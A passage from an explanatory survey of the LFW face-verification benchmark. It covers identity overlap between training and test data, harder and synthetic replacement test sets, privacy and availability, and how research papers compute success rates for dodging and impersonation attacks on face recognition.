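The test set was large enough for the systems of its time, though, since even the best method in 2007 made 1,653 mistakes. If errors split evenly between false matches and missed matches, a system with 99% accuracy makes 30 false matches, just enough for the rule of 30. At 99.67% it makes ten, just enough for the rule of ten. The best systems passed 99% in 2014 and 99.67% in 2015.

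The BLUFR results support the curators on comparing methods, since ranking those five systems by standard accuracy gives the same order as ranking them at the stricter threshold. But the five systems' accuracies ranged from 95.17% to 99.62%, whereas the leading systems now differ by only a few pairs, too few to predict which of them would reject fewer people at a border.

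## Test subjects who also appear in training data

LFW's rules forbid training on anyone in the test, but many networks have been trained on photographs of George W. Bush and other people who appear in its pairs. This identity overlap could raise a network's score without making it better at recognizing people it hasn't seen. On LFW, overlap changes the score by a few pairs at most, but it may hide a large share of the errors at the much stricter thresholds that security systems use. The evidence for that larger effect comes from photographs outside LFW.

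### Why the same people recur

LFW contains only people whom its creators could name. Builders of training sets need names too, and the easiest way to get millions of named faces is to search the web for celebrities by name. *MS-Celeb-1M* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) set researchers the task of recognizing a million celebrities and offered ten million web photographs for training. MS1MV2 is a cleaned version of that collection, with 5.8 million photographs of about 85,000 people. *WebFace260M* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) took a million names from the MS-Celeb-1M list and three million from the film database IMDb, then downloaded photographs through Google's image search. Two older training sets, VGGFace and CASIA-WebFace, also consist of celebrities, according to *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (2022).

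Dai and colleagues found that overlap depends heavily on where a test's photographs come from. They searched WebFace42M, the cleaned version of WebFace260M, for the people in five test sets of masked faces. The search flagged 60% and 49% of the people in two sets drawn from lists of Chinese celebrities. It flagged at most 0.3% in the other three sets, whose makers took their own photographs.

Some developers remove test subjects before training, as Megvii did by hand. *Loss Function Search for Face Recognition* (2020) compared names with those in the test sets and dropped 696 people from CASIA-WebFace and 14,718 from a version of MS-Celeb-1M. The builders of WebFace42M compared faces instead. According to *Masked Face Recognition Challenge* (2021), they removed anyone whose average embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with someone in LFW, IJB-C or several other test sets. The extended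 version of *WebFace260M* (2022) shows that this removed 10,964 people, or about one in 190.

Removing test subjects from WebFace42M seems to have worked for LFW. When Dai and colleagues searched the training set for LFW's people, they found about as many matches as their method would produce by mistake. The removal worked less well for IJB-C, where they flagged 14.3% of the people. After having humans check 100 of those flagged, they estimate that about 10% of IJB-C's people are still in the training set.

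### Finding LFW's people in MS1MV2

Wu and colleagues searched MS1MV2 for the people in LFW's 6,000 test pairs. For each image in each pair, they used a network trained on Glint360K to find the two most similar photographs in MS1MV2, which produced 24,000 candidate pairs. Human annotators then marked whether each candidate pair showed the same person and whether its two images were the same photograph.

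The annotators sometimes disagreed with the network. Wu and colleagues re-examined 183 candidates that the network scored at least 0.8 but annotators had marked as different people, and 331 that it scored 0.4 or less but annotators had marked as the same person. They published examples of both kinds and believe that every example shows a true match. The network had trouble with changes in brightness and partly covered faces, while the annotators had missed some matches.

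MS1MV2 also contains 2,009 of the 4,281 people in the test pairs (46.93%). This percentage doesn't apply to all 5,749 people in LFW, because Wu and colleagues didn't look for the 1,468 who aren't in any test pair.

They also found that 384 of the 7,701 photographs in the test pairs, or 5%, had a duplicate or near-duplicate in MS1MV2. If those photographs are spread evenly, about one test pair in ten includes a picture with a copy or near-copy in the training data of a network trained on MS1MV2.

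### Retraining without the shared people

The simplest way to look for an effect of training on the test subjects is to compare a network's results on people it has and hasn't trained on. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2020) did this with an identification test. The network ranked the right person first 79.71% of the time for people in its training data and 75.73% of the time for others. But the two groups contain different people, and one group's photographs may be easier to identify.

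Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the test the same and changing the training data. They first had to deal with labeling errors in MS1MV2, where the 2,009 shared people filled 2,195 folders, mostly because some people's photographs were split across several folders. Arnold Schwarzenegger, for example, has at least three. Training treats each folder as a different person, so the model is trained to separate photographs of the same man. In *Different Defects, Different Effects*, Dias, Ribeiro Pinto and colleagues (2026) found split identities in the newer MS1MV3 as well.

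Wu and colleagues made three versions of MS1MV2, each without 2,195 of the original folders:

- The first leaves out every folder that shows someone from LFW's test pairs.
- The second keeps those folders and leaves out 2,195 others at random.
- The third is the same as the second, except that it merges the split folders of LFW's people.

They trained six methods on each version. The table gives the number of mistakes on LFW's 6,000 pairs:

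| Method | Without LFW's people | With LFW's people, folders split | With LFW's people, folders merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| SphereFace | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| ArcFace | 12 | 10 | 17 |
| CurricularFace | 11 | 11 | 13 |
| MagFace | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| AdaFace | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| **Total** | **77** | **66** | **76** |

With merged folders, overlap helped four methods get one to three more pairs right, but ArcFace got five more wrong and CurricularFace two more. Across all six methods, the net effect was one fewer mistake in 36,000 decisions. With split folders, it was 11 fewer, or about two per method, and differences this small could easily be noise.

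The effect is clearer on four harder tests that show the same people. CALFW pairs photographs taken at different ages, and CPLFW pairs different head angles. MLFW adds computer-drawn masks to CALFW's photographs, while TALFW alters LFW's photographs to fool face recognition networks. The averages below compare the version with merged folders to the one without LFW's people:

| Test | Accuracy without LFW's people (%) | Accuracy with them (%) | Gain (points) | Range across methods (points) |
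|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 99.79 | 99.79 | 0.00 | −0.08 to +0.05 |
| CALFW | 96.05 | 96.12 | 0.07 | −0.05 to +0.21 |
| CPLFW | 92.96 | 93.11 | 0.14 | +0.01 to +0.32 |
| MLFW | 89.55 | 90.18 | 0.63 | +0.15 to +1.01 |
| TALFW | 63.41 | 64.43 | 1.02 | +0.34 to +1.95 |

These averages differ from the paper's summary, which gives the gain as 0.04 points on LFW and 1.01 on MLFW. The summary row is labeled as an average over all methods but mostly repeats the results for CosFace alone.

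All six methods gained on both MLFW and TALFW, so chance is unlikely to explain those gains. A gain of one percentage point on TALFW means about 60 more pairs judged correctly, enough to make a network look more resistant to attack than it would be on faces of people who aren't in its training data.

### A fixed network and a stricter threshold

Wu and colleagues measured only accuracy, which on LFW depends on a fairly loose threshold. Dai and colleagues looked at stricter thresholds. They used a single network, trained on WebFace42M, and removed people from the test instead of from the training data.

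Dai and colleagues took their test photographs from MS1MV3, normally a training set, rather than from LFW. They used up to four photographs of each of its 93,431 people. To find out which of these people were also in WebFace42M, they searched for each one among its two million people. In a search that large, even someone who isn't there may have a close look-alike. To set a threshold, they took 4,000 people from WebFace42M, hid each one's own entry and searched for them among everyone else. Only 0.1% of those searches produced a similarity above 0.52, so they treated any higher score as a sign of overlap.

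By this measure, 88.6% of the people in MS1MV3 were also in WebFace42M. Dai and colleagues removed them, along with likely duplicates among the rest, which left 10,102 people. They then set a new threshold for each target false match rate (FMR) and measured the false non-match rate (FNMR). They also tried the remaining people at the old threshold, the one that suited the full test:

| FMR | FNMR, everyone (%) | FNMR, remaining people at the old threshold (%) | FNMR, remaining people at the new threshold (%) |
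|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 0.46 | 1.53 | 1.65 |
| One in 100,000 | 0.71 | 2.40 | 4.49 |
| One in a million | 1.38 | 4.72 | 19.14 |

Removing the people who appeared in both the training and test data made the false non-match rate 3.6 times as high at a false match rate of one in 10,000, and 13.9 times as high at one in a million.

The test's smaller size doesn't explain the rise. Dai and colleagues drew 20 random groups of that size from the full 93,431 people, and the FNMR at one in a million stayed between 1.24% and 1.87%.

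### Why the threshold moves

Training separates only the people in the training data, so two different people who both appear there will rarely get a very high similarity score. Two people the network has never seen may still get a high score.

Having test subjects in the training data makes almost no difference to the scores of ordinary mismatched pairs. In Dai and colleagues' test, one mismatched pair in 1,000 scored above 0.149 when most people were in the network's training data, and above 0.150 when they weren't. The overlap does affect the few highest scores, which determine a strict threshold. For a false match rate of one in a million, the threshold was 0.34 with everyone included and 0.53 with only people outside the training data.

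A tester who uses people from the training data would therefore set the threshold too low. At 0.34, the system would accept pairs of different people outside the training data more often than the target of one in a million, though still less than once in 10,000. Raising the threshold to 0.53 restores the target rate, but the system then rejects many more pairs that show the same person.

Training also pulls together the embeddings of each person in the training data, which makes their matched pairs easier. To measure this effect, Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, trained 180 networks and compared how tightly each person's embeddings clustered for people in the training data and others from the same collection. After the longest training on 1,000 people, their best measure of clustering ranked a person in the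 training data above one outside it at least 99% of the time. With 100,000 people in the training data, this fell to 64–73%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

### How far to trust the 19%

Unfamiliarity is a plausible cause of the rise, but it may not explain all of it. The 10,102 remaining people are not a random sample of MS1MV3, because a search by face is more likely to miss people whose photographs are blurred or mislabeled. These people tend to stay in the test and make it harder. The random groups show that group size doesn't matter, but they can't rule out this selection effect.

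The remaining data appear to be messier. Removing likely duplicates cut the number of people by about 5% in this group, compared with 2% in the full collection. Dai and colleagues looked only for duplicates with a similarity above 0.70. If one person is still listed under two names and those photographs score 0.6, the test counts them as a false match. At an FMR of one in a million, the test should produce only about 51 independent false matches, so a few dozen such errors could raise the threshold considerably.

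Wu and colleagues' results are another reason for caution. In Dai and colleagues' test, the FNMR more than tripled even at the old threshold. But when Wu and colleagues left LFW's people out of training, accuracy on CPLFW, where networks get about 7% of pairs wrong, fell by only 0.14 points. The two studies used different training sets and thresholds, but the comparison suggests that part of the tripling comes from harder photographs.

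The choice of photographs can matter even more than overlap. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues took a network trained on MS1MV3 and tested it on 150,000 people from WebFace42M whom they had not found in MS1MV3. The FNMR at a false match rate of one in a million was 18.52% with four random photographs of each person, but 0.85% with the first four in each person's folder, which tend to be more alike.

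So 19.14% isn't a forecast for a border gate, and the factor of 13.9 may not apply to other data. Still, overlap could distort comparisons between networks. On the full test, a public network trained on fewer people from the same source had an FNMR 3.2 times that of Dai and colleagues' network. After the removal, its FNMR was only 1.5 times as high as theirs.

### Independent comparisons in IJB-C

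Researchers often report results at an FMR of one in a million on IJB-C, although its mismatched comparisons involve only 3,531 people. Dai and colleagues estimated how many independent comparisons these are worth by redrawing the people at random 1,000 times and measuring how much the FMR varied:

| FMR | False matches observed | Equivalent independent comparisons | Equivalent independent false matches |
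|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 1,563 | 1.21 million | 121 |
| One in 100,000 | 156 | 1.54 million | 15 |
| One in a million | 15 | 2.70 million | 2.7 |

The 15 false matches at a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million don't satisfy the rule of ten, because they provide less information than three independent ones would. IJB-C can therefore support an FMR of one in 100,000 under the rule of ten, or one in 10,000 under the rule of 30. These estimates come from one network, and another might confuse different people.

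The estimate at one in a million is about 43% of the 6.2 million possible pairs of people in IJB-C. If the same share held for LFW, a test of every possible pair of people would amount to about seven million independent comparisons, still too few for the rule of ten.

### What this means for LFW scores

A model can score about 99.8% on LFW without having trained on the people in the test. Wu and colleagues trained six methods without those people, and all six scored between 99.75% and 99.82%.

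Networks trained on a collection with no known overlap with LFW give similar results. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification*, trained five methods on MS1MV2 and on WebFace4M, a smaller set from the same source as WebFace42M. Öztürk and Marcel compared identifiers and found none of LFW's people in WebFace4M. The five methods averaged 12 mistakes on LFW when trained on MS1MV2 and about 13 when trained on WebFace4M.

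Dai and colleagues' measurements suggest why overlap has so little effect on LFW. A score of 99.8% implies an FMR of 0.2% if errors split evenly between matched and mismatched pairs. At that rate, people who appear in the training data need almost the same threshold as people who don't. The same should be true of BLUFR's results at an FMR of 0.1%. The thresholds diverge only at much stricter rates, and LFW's 3,000 mismatched pairs are too few to measure those. Neither study tested LFW's photographs at those rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

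## Harder and synthetic test sets made to replace the original pairs

BLUFR made LFW harder by applying a stricter threshold to the same photographs. Most later variants keep the original scoring, with 6,000 pairs in ten folds, and use different pairs. They also keep LFW's people. Wu and colleagues counted the people and photographs in each set:

| Test set | Matched pairs | Mismatched pairs | People | Photographs |
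|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | random | random | 4,281 | 7,701 |
| FGLFW | LFW's own | look-alikes | 2,810 | 6,091 |
| CALFW | far apart in age | same sex and race | 2,996 | 7,156 |
| CPLFW | different head angles | same sex and race | 2,296 | 5,984 |
| XQLFW | different picture quality | same sex and race, different picture quality | 3,743 | 7,263 |

### Look-alikes

*Fine-grained face verification* (2017) introduced Fine-grained LFW (FGLFW), which some papers call SLLFW. The test set keeps LFW's matched pairs but replaces the mismatched ones with 3,000 pairs of similar-looking people, which crowd workers picked from LFW's photographs.

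People who took both tests scored 99.85% on LFW (9 mistakes) and 92.03% on FGLFW (about 478 mistakes). If they judged the same-person pairs equally well both times, they mistook about one in six look-alike pairs for the same person. The accuracy of algorithms at the time fell by 10–20%. People and the creators' network tended to fail on different pairs, so combining their scores raised accuracy from 92% for people alone to 96%.

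Networks have since improved, and Wu and colleagues report that current ones score over 97% on FGLFW. However, the crowd workers could choose lookalikes only from people in LFW, and a real impostor, such as a twin, might resemble the target more closely.

### Age gaps

Matched pairs in LFW usually show someone at about the same age, because the photographs come from a short period of news coverage. Two random people often differ in age by much more. Zheng, Deng and Hu (2017), in *Cross-Age LFW*, measured this cue with a program that estimates age from a face, then built CALFW to remove it:

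| Average age gap (years) | LFW | CALFW |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 4.94 | 16.61 |
| Mismatched pairs | 14.85 | 16.14 |

To show how much such cues can help, the researchers tested a rule that never compares two faces directly. It accepts a pair only if the two people have the same sex and race and their estimated ages are no more than ten years apart. The rule scored 86.23% on LFW, well above the 79.35% that Pinto and colleagues' system reached in 2009. On CALFW it scored 51.80%, close to guessing, even after they raised the allowed age gap to 26 years to suit the new pairs.

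Zheng and colleagues collected new photographs for CALFW, though some later papers describe it as a rearrangement of LFW's pairs. They asked 300 student volunteers to search the web for the people in LFW, using extra search words such as "young" and "childhood", and to find two pictures of each person as far apart in age as possible. The researchers checked the names by comparing the results with the LFW photographs. If they were still unsure, they read the original web page, and if that didn't help, three people voted. The researchers concede that some names may still be wrong.

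Cross-Age LFW (CALFW) matches the photos of each person that are furthest apart in age, and draws mismatched pairs at random from people of the same sex and race. Two networks of the time were much less accurate on it, and their ranking reversed. VGG-Face fell from 97.85% on LFW to 86.50% on CALFW, while Noisy Softmax fell from 99.18% to 82.52%.

### Head angle and picture quality

Nearly all of LFW's faces look almost straight at the camera, so random pairs hardly test whether a system can match a front view to a side view. *Attentional Feature-Pair Relation Networks for Accurate Face Recognition* (2019) reports that the makers of CPLFW searched for 3,000 pairs showing the same person at different head angles. Their own description, reproduced in Papers With Code 2's *CPLFW*, adds that they avoided pairing different people who differ in sex or race.

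Knoche and colleagues built XQLFW using quality scores they had computed for every LFW photograph. They drew pairs at random, much as LFW's creators had, but kept only those whose two scores differed by at least 0.15. The original photographs varied too little in quality, so the same people kept appearing and the first version included only 2,450 people. The researchers then blurred and shrank up to half of each person's photographs and drew the pairs again.

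They tested six networks on LFW and both versions:

| Network | LFW (%) | Undamaged version (%) | XQLFW (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceTransformer | 99.70 | 99.35 | 87.90 |
| MagFace | 99.63 | 99.35 | 76.95 |
| ArcFace | 99.50 | 99.13 | 74.22 |
| BT-M | 99.30 | 99.10 | 83.60 |
| ST-M1 | 97.30 | 96.50 | 90.97 |
| ST-M2 | 95.87 | 94.77 | 90.82 |

ST-M1 and ST-M2, which were trained to handle mixed resolutions, are the worst two on LFW and the best two on XQLFW. A buyer who needed a network for blurry images and chose by LFW score would have picked the wrong one. The order on XQLFW also depends on the threshold, with FaceTransformer doing best at very low false match rates.

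The mismatched pairs in the middle column never differ in sex or race, yet the four most accurate networks lost at most 0.37 percentage points. Differences in sex and race helped a crude rule a lot, but good networks evidently don't need them to score above 99% on LFW. Most of the much larger drop on XQLFW comes from the damage to the pictures.

### What the lower scores show

Wu and colleagues tested 15 networks, made by training five methods on each of three collections. The table gives average accuracies, with the lowest and highest of the 15 in the last column:

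| Test set | Trained on MS1MV2 (%) | Trained on WebFace4M (%) | Trained on Glint360K (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 99.80 | 99.79 | 99.79 | 99.73–99.82 |
| CALFW | 96.07 | 96.05 | 96.14 | 95.97–96.18 |
| CPLFW | 93.11 | 94.32 | 94.68 | 92.92–94.98 |

A network trained on MS1MV2 makes about 12 mistakes on LFW, 236 on CALFW and 413 on CPLFW. All three tests draw their people from the same list, which means much of the network's 99.8% accuracy on LFW must depend on which photographs are in the test.

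A harder test doesn't necessarily separate systems better. On CPLFW, every network trained on MS1MV2 did worse than the other ten, which is a useful result about training data. On CALFW, the scores of all 15 networks are within 13 pairs of each other. The networks may be failing on mostly the same pairs, because those photographs are extremely difficult or because some are labeled with the wrong name.

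Age alone probably isn't the reason. In NIST's tests, the best system rejects very few pairs of mugshots of the same person taken at least 12 years apart, even at a strict threshold. But mugshots are posed, and these pairs don't match adults with their childhood photos.

The drops also can't be attributed to age or head angle alone, because CALFW and CPLFW changed the mismatched pairs too. They don't show how accurate one installed system would be on a mixture of easy and hard photographs, because each test has its own threshold, fitted to its own training folds, while a border gate has to use one threshold for everybody.

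These sets share some of LFW's weaknesses because they keep its format and people. None has enough mismatched pairs to measure low false match rates, and Wu and colleagues point out that CALFW and CPLFW, like LFW, include people who also appear in the MS1MV2 training set.

Medvedev, Shadmand and Gonçalves (2023), in *Young Labeled Faces in the Wild (YLFW)*, kept the pair format but used 9,810 photographs of 3,069 children and teenagers, with pairs balanced across four racial groups. They didn't start from lists of celebrities, so the usual training collections are less likely to include the same people. They also explain that small pair tests remain attractive because larger ones take a lot of computing time. The one-to-one test on IJB-C, for example, needs about 500,000 embeddings and 15 million comparisons.

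### Hard pairs without damaged photographs

Wu and colleagues object to making tests harder by blurring faces or drawing masks on them, because good photographs can be hard enough. They built three "Goldilocks" sets, meant to be neither too easy nor too hard:

- **Hadrian** uses police mugshots of men. Matched pairs show a man clean-shaven in one photograph and with a full beard in the other, while mismatched pairs show two men with full beards.
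- **Eclipse** uses mugshots of men and women without facial hair. Matched pairs combine an underexposed photograph with an overexposed one. In mismatched pairs, both photographs are too dark or both are too bright.
- **ND-Twins** uses photographs from a twins festival in Twinsburg, Ohio. Mismatched pairs show identical twins, while matched pairs differ in head angle or in whether the photograph was taken indoors.

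The same 15 networks averaged 92.62% on Hadrian, 82.81% on Eclipse and 71.56% on ND-Twins. The networks were trained mostly on web photographs, so mugshots in general might have lowered their scores. To check, Wu and colleagues drew 6,000 random pairs from the same mugshot collection, and every network scored at least 99.78%. The low scores on Hadrian and Eclipse therefore came from the beards, the lighting and the way the researchers picked the pairs.

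Wu and colleagues used a face recognition network to find pairs that look misleadingly similar or different, and kept the most difficult. Their first version of ND-Twins was so hard that no network beat guessing. They made it easier by choosing photographs partly at random and using each one in at most six pairs, whereas a photograph in LFW can appear in as many as 12. The 71.56% figure is useful for comparing networks on the same pairs, but because the pairs were selected for difficulty, it doesn't estimate how often a phone would tell its owner from a twin.

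The same caution applies to differences between groups. On Eclipse, the five networks trained on MS1MV2 scored 94–97% on Black men, 92–94% on white men, 73–74% on Black women and 65–68% on white women. Wu and colleagues picked the hardest 1,000 candidate pairs of each kind for each group, but they had ten times as many photographs of white women as of Black men, and a larger pool is likely to contain harder pairs. Pool size can't explain the 20-point gap between Black women and white men, though, because the pools for those two groups were about the same size.

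### Consent and finding a copy

Erik Learned-Miller, one of LFW's creators, said that its role as a challenge problem was largely over because it had become too easy for many algorithms. He wanted researchers to turn to fairness, privacy and rules for using face recognition. Biometric Update quoted him in *Labeled Faces in the Wild creators and Anil Jain each honoured*, its report on a 2019 award for LFW's creators.

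Harder sets of real photographs don't solve the privacy problem. LFW's photographs came from news sites and CALFW's from search engines, not from volunteers. The institution that owns the mugshots in Hadrian and Eclipse gave Wu and colleagues permission to share them, which isn't the same as consent from the people pictured. Anyone who wants ND-Twins has to sign a license agreement because of the ethics conditions under which researchers took the photographs.

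Privacy law adds to the pressure to replace older test sets. Borsukiewicz and colleagues cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which restrict the collection and use of biometric data. Researchers who gather faces now typically need explicit consent and ethics committee approval. Owners have withdrawn some older collections, and many can't legally share their data once privacy or consent requirements change. Other researchers then can't reproduce results that depend on those photographs.

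LFW has become harder to download. In *Unable to load the LFW dataset*, TensorFlow Datasets user antoninasereb reported that downloads had failed for about a month because the university's web address no longer worked. PyTorch's *LFWPairs*, a guide to loading the test pairs in another software library, says that automatic download is no longer available and points to a copy on Kaggle, a data-sharing site. Neither page says the collection was withdrawn. Academic Torrents, which shares research data, also lists the archive that Huang and colleagues released.

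Anyone using a copy should check whether it contains the original or the aligned photographs. Huang and colleagues published a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, for each of their main image archives. A copy with the same checksum is almost certainly unchanged. If a site has repackaged the photographs, its archive will have a different checksum even if the pictures are identical.

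### Tests made of invented faces

Image generators can now produce several pictures of the same nonexistent person, so a test could use matched and mismatched pairs without any real faces. Borsukiewicz and colleagues published the first broad check of this idea in July 2026. They tested 24 networks on 12 synthetic sets and seven real ones, including LFW, CALFW and CPLFW. They drew 3,000 matched and 3,000 mismatched pairs at random from each synthetic set.

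A synthetic test doesn't have to give the same accuracy as LFW to be useful, but it should put networks in a similar order. The researchers measured this with Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of networks and *d*ᵢ is how many places network *i* moves between the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

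Accuracy on the two best synthetic sets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, correlated above 0.85 with accuracy on the real sets, only slightly less than the real sets correlated with one another. With 24 networks, a correlation of 0.85 means a network typically moves about four places in the ranking. That is good enough to tell strong networks from weak ones, but not to choose between two with adjacent ranks near the top.

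The researchers also ranked the networks by their error rates. This table gives average correlations with the seven real sets for five of the 12 synthetic ones. The three middle columns rank networks by their false non-match rate (FNMR) at a fixed false match rate (FMR):

| Synthetic set | Equal error rate | FMR of one in 100 | FMR of one in 1,000 | No false matches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
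| MorphFace | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Vec2Face | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| DCFace | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| SynMulti-PIE | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| ControlFace10k | −0.38 | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.56 | −0.52 |

The two best synthetic sets agree least with the real sets when the threshold allows no false matches. The real sets also agree least with each other at that threshold, with average correlations between 0.58 and 0.78. This is expected because the threshold depends on a single mismatched pair. Synthetic sets add another risk, since a generator may occasionally give two supposedly different people almost the same face.

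SynMulti-PIE and ControlFace10k did worst, although they were made for evaluation and most of the others for training. In ControlFace10k, many of the invented people look too much alike. Its correlations are negative, so networks that do well on real photographs tend to do badly on it. SynMulti-PIE has some matched pairs that look too different for any reasonable network to match, and other pairs that are too easy to be informative.

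Synthetic pictures also need more than realism to replace the original pairs. By a standard statistical measure, the pictures in the CemiFace set are closer to real photographs than those in Vec2Face, but CemiFace's average rank correlation was only 0.65.

Even the best synthetic sets can't replace real ones for measuring error rates. Accuracy on MorphFace differed from accuracy on LFW by 4.5 percentage points on average. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the false non-match rate on MorphFace differed from the rate on the real sets by 12 points on average.

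The choice of networks may also have made some synthetic sets look better than they are. Seven of the 24 networks were trained only on synthetic faces, including faces from the Vec2Face generator. Such a network could have an advantage on pictures from the same source, much as a network trained on celebrities could have one on LFW.

Synthetic tests still require some real faces. Developers generally train the generators on photographs of real people. Borsukiewicz and colleagues also recommend checking any new synthetic set against real benchmarks before relying on it, so someone has to keep usable copies of real test pairs such as LFW's.

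## How attack success is computed from the pairs

An attack success rate (ASR) is an error rate measured on pairs with an altered photograph. Researchers typically change one photograph in each pair, often too slightly for people to notice, and count how often the system gives the wrong answer the attacker wants. Papers differ in which pairs they count and what they divide by, so the same attack can have several success rates.

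### Dodging and impersonation

A test of dodging starts from matched pairs, and the attacker succeeds when the system rejects one. Write *x*′ᵢ for the embedding of the altered photograph in pair *i*, and *y*ᵢ for the embedding of the other photograph. With *M* matched pairs and a threshold τ,

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{dodging}} = \frac{\text{matched pairs with } s(x'_i, y_i) < \tau}{M}$$

A test of impersonation starts from mismatched pairs, and the attacker succeeds when the system accepts one. With *N* mismatched pairs,

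$$\text{ASR}_{\text{impersonation}} = \frac{\text{mismatched pairs with } s(x'_i, y_i) \geq \tau}{N}$$

The success rate of dodging attacks is the false non-match rate (FNMR) on altered photographs, and the success rate of impersonation attacks is the false match rate (FMR) on altered photographs. Suppose the threshold is 0.45. A dodging attack that lowers a matched pair's score from 0.64 to 0.31 succeeds. An impersonation attack that raises a mismatched pair's score from 0.17 to 0.40 fails because the score is still below the threshold, even though it more than doubled.

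Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) use one formula for both cases in *RobFR*, a software library for testing how well face recognition resists attack. The formula gives the share of pairs the system gets wrong. They set each network's threshold beforehand by applying LFW's standard procedure to ordinary photographs.

Testers also need a rule for photographs in which the detector finds no face. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, count these as successful dodges, because a system that can't find a face can't match it. For the same reason, an impersonator whose face the detector misses has failed.

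Researchers need to measure impersonation and dodging rates separately, because an altered photograph can match its target and still match the attacker. Suppose the embeddings of two people are at right angles, with a similarity of 0. An embedding halfway between them has a similarity of about 0.71 to each, well above the thresholds that many networks use. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, found that most photographs that achieved impersonation against an unfamiliar network did not also achieve dodging. A criminal who used one could pass as the victim, but the system could still link the photograph to the criminal.

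A success rate also depends on how much the attacker may change. Yang and colleagues therefore plot it against the size of the change. They also find the smallest successful change for each pair and report the median, the size at which half the attacks succeed. With no change, their formula gives the system's ordinary error rate.

In their LFW tests where attackers had the model, the median impersonation needed a smaller change than the median dodge for 14 of the 15 ordinary networks, although they describe impersonation as generally harder. Which attack needs the smaller change depends partly on the threshold, since a stricter threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier.

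### What the attacker knows

The same formulas apply whatever the attacker knows, but the results differ. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can calculate how changing a photograph will affect its score. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the model but may be able to submit photographs and see either the similarity scores or only whether the system accepts. In a transfer attack, an attacker with no access at all prepares photographs using a different network, hoping they will also fool the target.

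Kilany and Mahfouz add a semi-white-box category, in which the attacker needs the model only while training a program that alters photographs.

Attacks can succeed much more often when they use the target service's similarity scores. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, tested Amazon's face comparison service with generated faces meant to match people in LFW. In one test, 47.96% of the faces succeeded at Amazon's default threshold when the researchers used no information from the service, and 91.45% when they used its similarity scores.

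The result of a transfer attack also depends on how closely the attacker's network resembles the target. Yang and colleagues found that altered photographs transferred well between networks of similar design. Parlayıcı and colleagues describe a common test in which researchers prepare the photographs using three of four standard networks and attack the fourth. They repeat this with each network as the target and average the four results. The attacker has no access to the target in this test, but the average may not apply to a commercial system with a very different network.

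### One experiment, three figures

Suppose a system accepts 2,700 of LFW's 3,000 matched pairs before a dodging attack and 900 afterwards, and all 900 are among the original 2,700. A paper could report any of these figures:

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate under attack | 2,100 rejected ÷ 3,000 pairs | 70% |
| Success among pairs first accepted | 1,800 newly rejected ÷ 2,700 pairs | 66.7% |
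| Drop in acceptance | 90% − 30% | 60 points |

The failure rate describes how the system performs on altered photographs, but it includes 300 pairs that the system would have rejected without the attack. The second figure excludes those pairs, so it is the best measure of how often the attack changes a correct answer. The third describes how much the attack worsens the system's performance over all matched pairs.

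The second figure can't always be calculated from the acceptance rates before and after the attack, so researchers have to track individual pairs to report it. If 100 of the 900 pairs accepted after the attack came from the 300 that the system first rejected, only 800 of the 2,700 pairs it first accepted were still accepted. Success among those 2,700 pairs would then be 1,900 out of 2,700, or 70.4%, while the other two figures would stay the same.

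The choice among the three figures hardly matters for a system that makes few mistakes on ordinary photographs. If the system had accepted 2,994 pairs before the attack, the figures would be 70%, 69.9% and 69.8 points. The choice matters much more for a weak system or a strict threshold. Megvii's 2015 system rejected 34% of the matched pairs in its own security test, so an attack that had no effect would still have had a failure rate of 34%.

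Some defenses also add errors to the success rate that no attacker caused, because they make a network misjudge more unaltered pairs. Yang and colleagues tested networks defended by adversarial training, which uses altered photographs to make a network more resistant. One of these networks judged only 91.3% of unaltered pairs correctly. Their formula divides by all pairs, so an attack that changed nothing would have an average success rate of 8.7% against this network, compared with 0.3% against their most accurate ordinary networks. The defended network did resist better, since attackers had to make much larger changes to fool it.

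A drop in percentage points can also understate an effect when success rates are close to 0% or 100%. Parlayıcı and colleagues showed this with dodging attacks on 300 photographs from FFHQ, a collection of faces from the photo site Flickr. They scored the altered photographs first by shrinking the whole photograph to the network's input size, and then by detecting and aligning the face beforehand, as installed systems do. Alignment lowered the success rate by 2.7 points for the smallest alterations, 22.2 points for medium ones and 5.2 points for the largest. Yet its average effect on the similarity score was nearly constant, between 0.028 and 0.037. The success rate changed less for the smallest and largest alterations because almost no attacks succeeded with the smallest and almost all did with the largest.

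Researchers can also measure success per attacker instead of per comparison. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026), which uses faces from LFW's test pairs, allows the attacker 5, 10 or 30 photographs and counts a success if any of them matches the target. More attempts raise the success rate even if the attacker uses ordinary photographs of strangers. At an FMR of one in 1,000, an attacker with 30 such photographs would succeed about 3% of the time.

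### Why accuracy may fall only to half

Accuracy over all 6,000 pairs can make an attack look less successful than it was. If the threshold stays fixed and the attacker alters a photograph in every pair, aiming for dodging in the matched pairs and impersonation in the mismatched ones, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{dodging}} + \text{ASR}_{\text{impersonation}}}{2}$$

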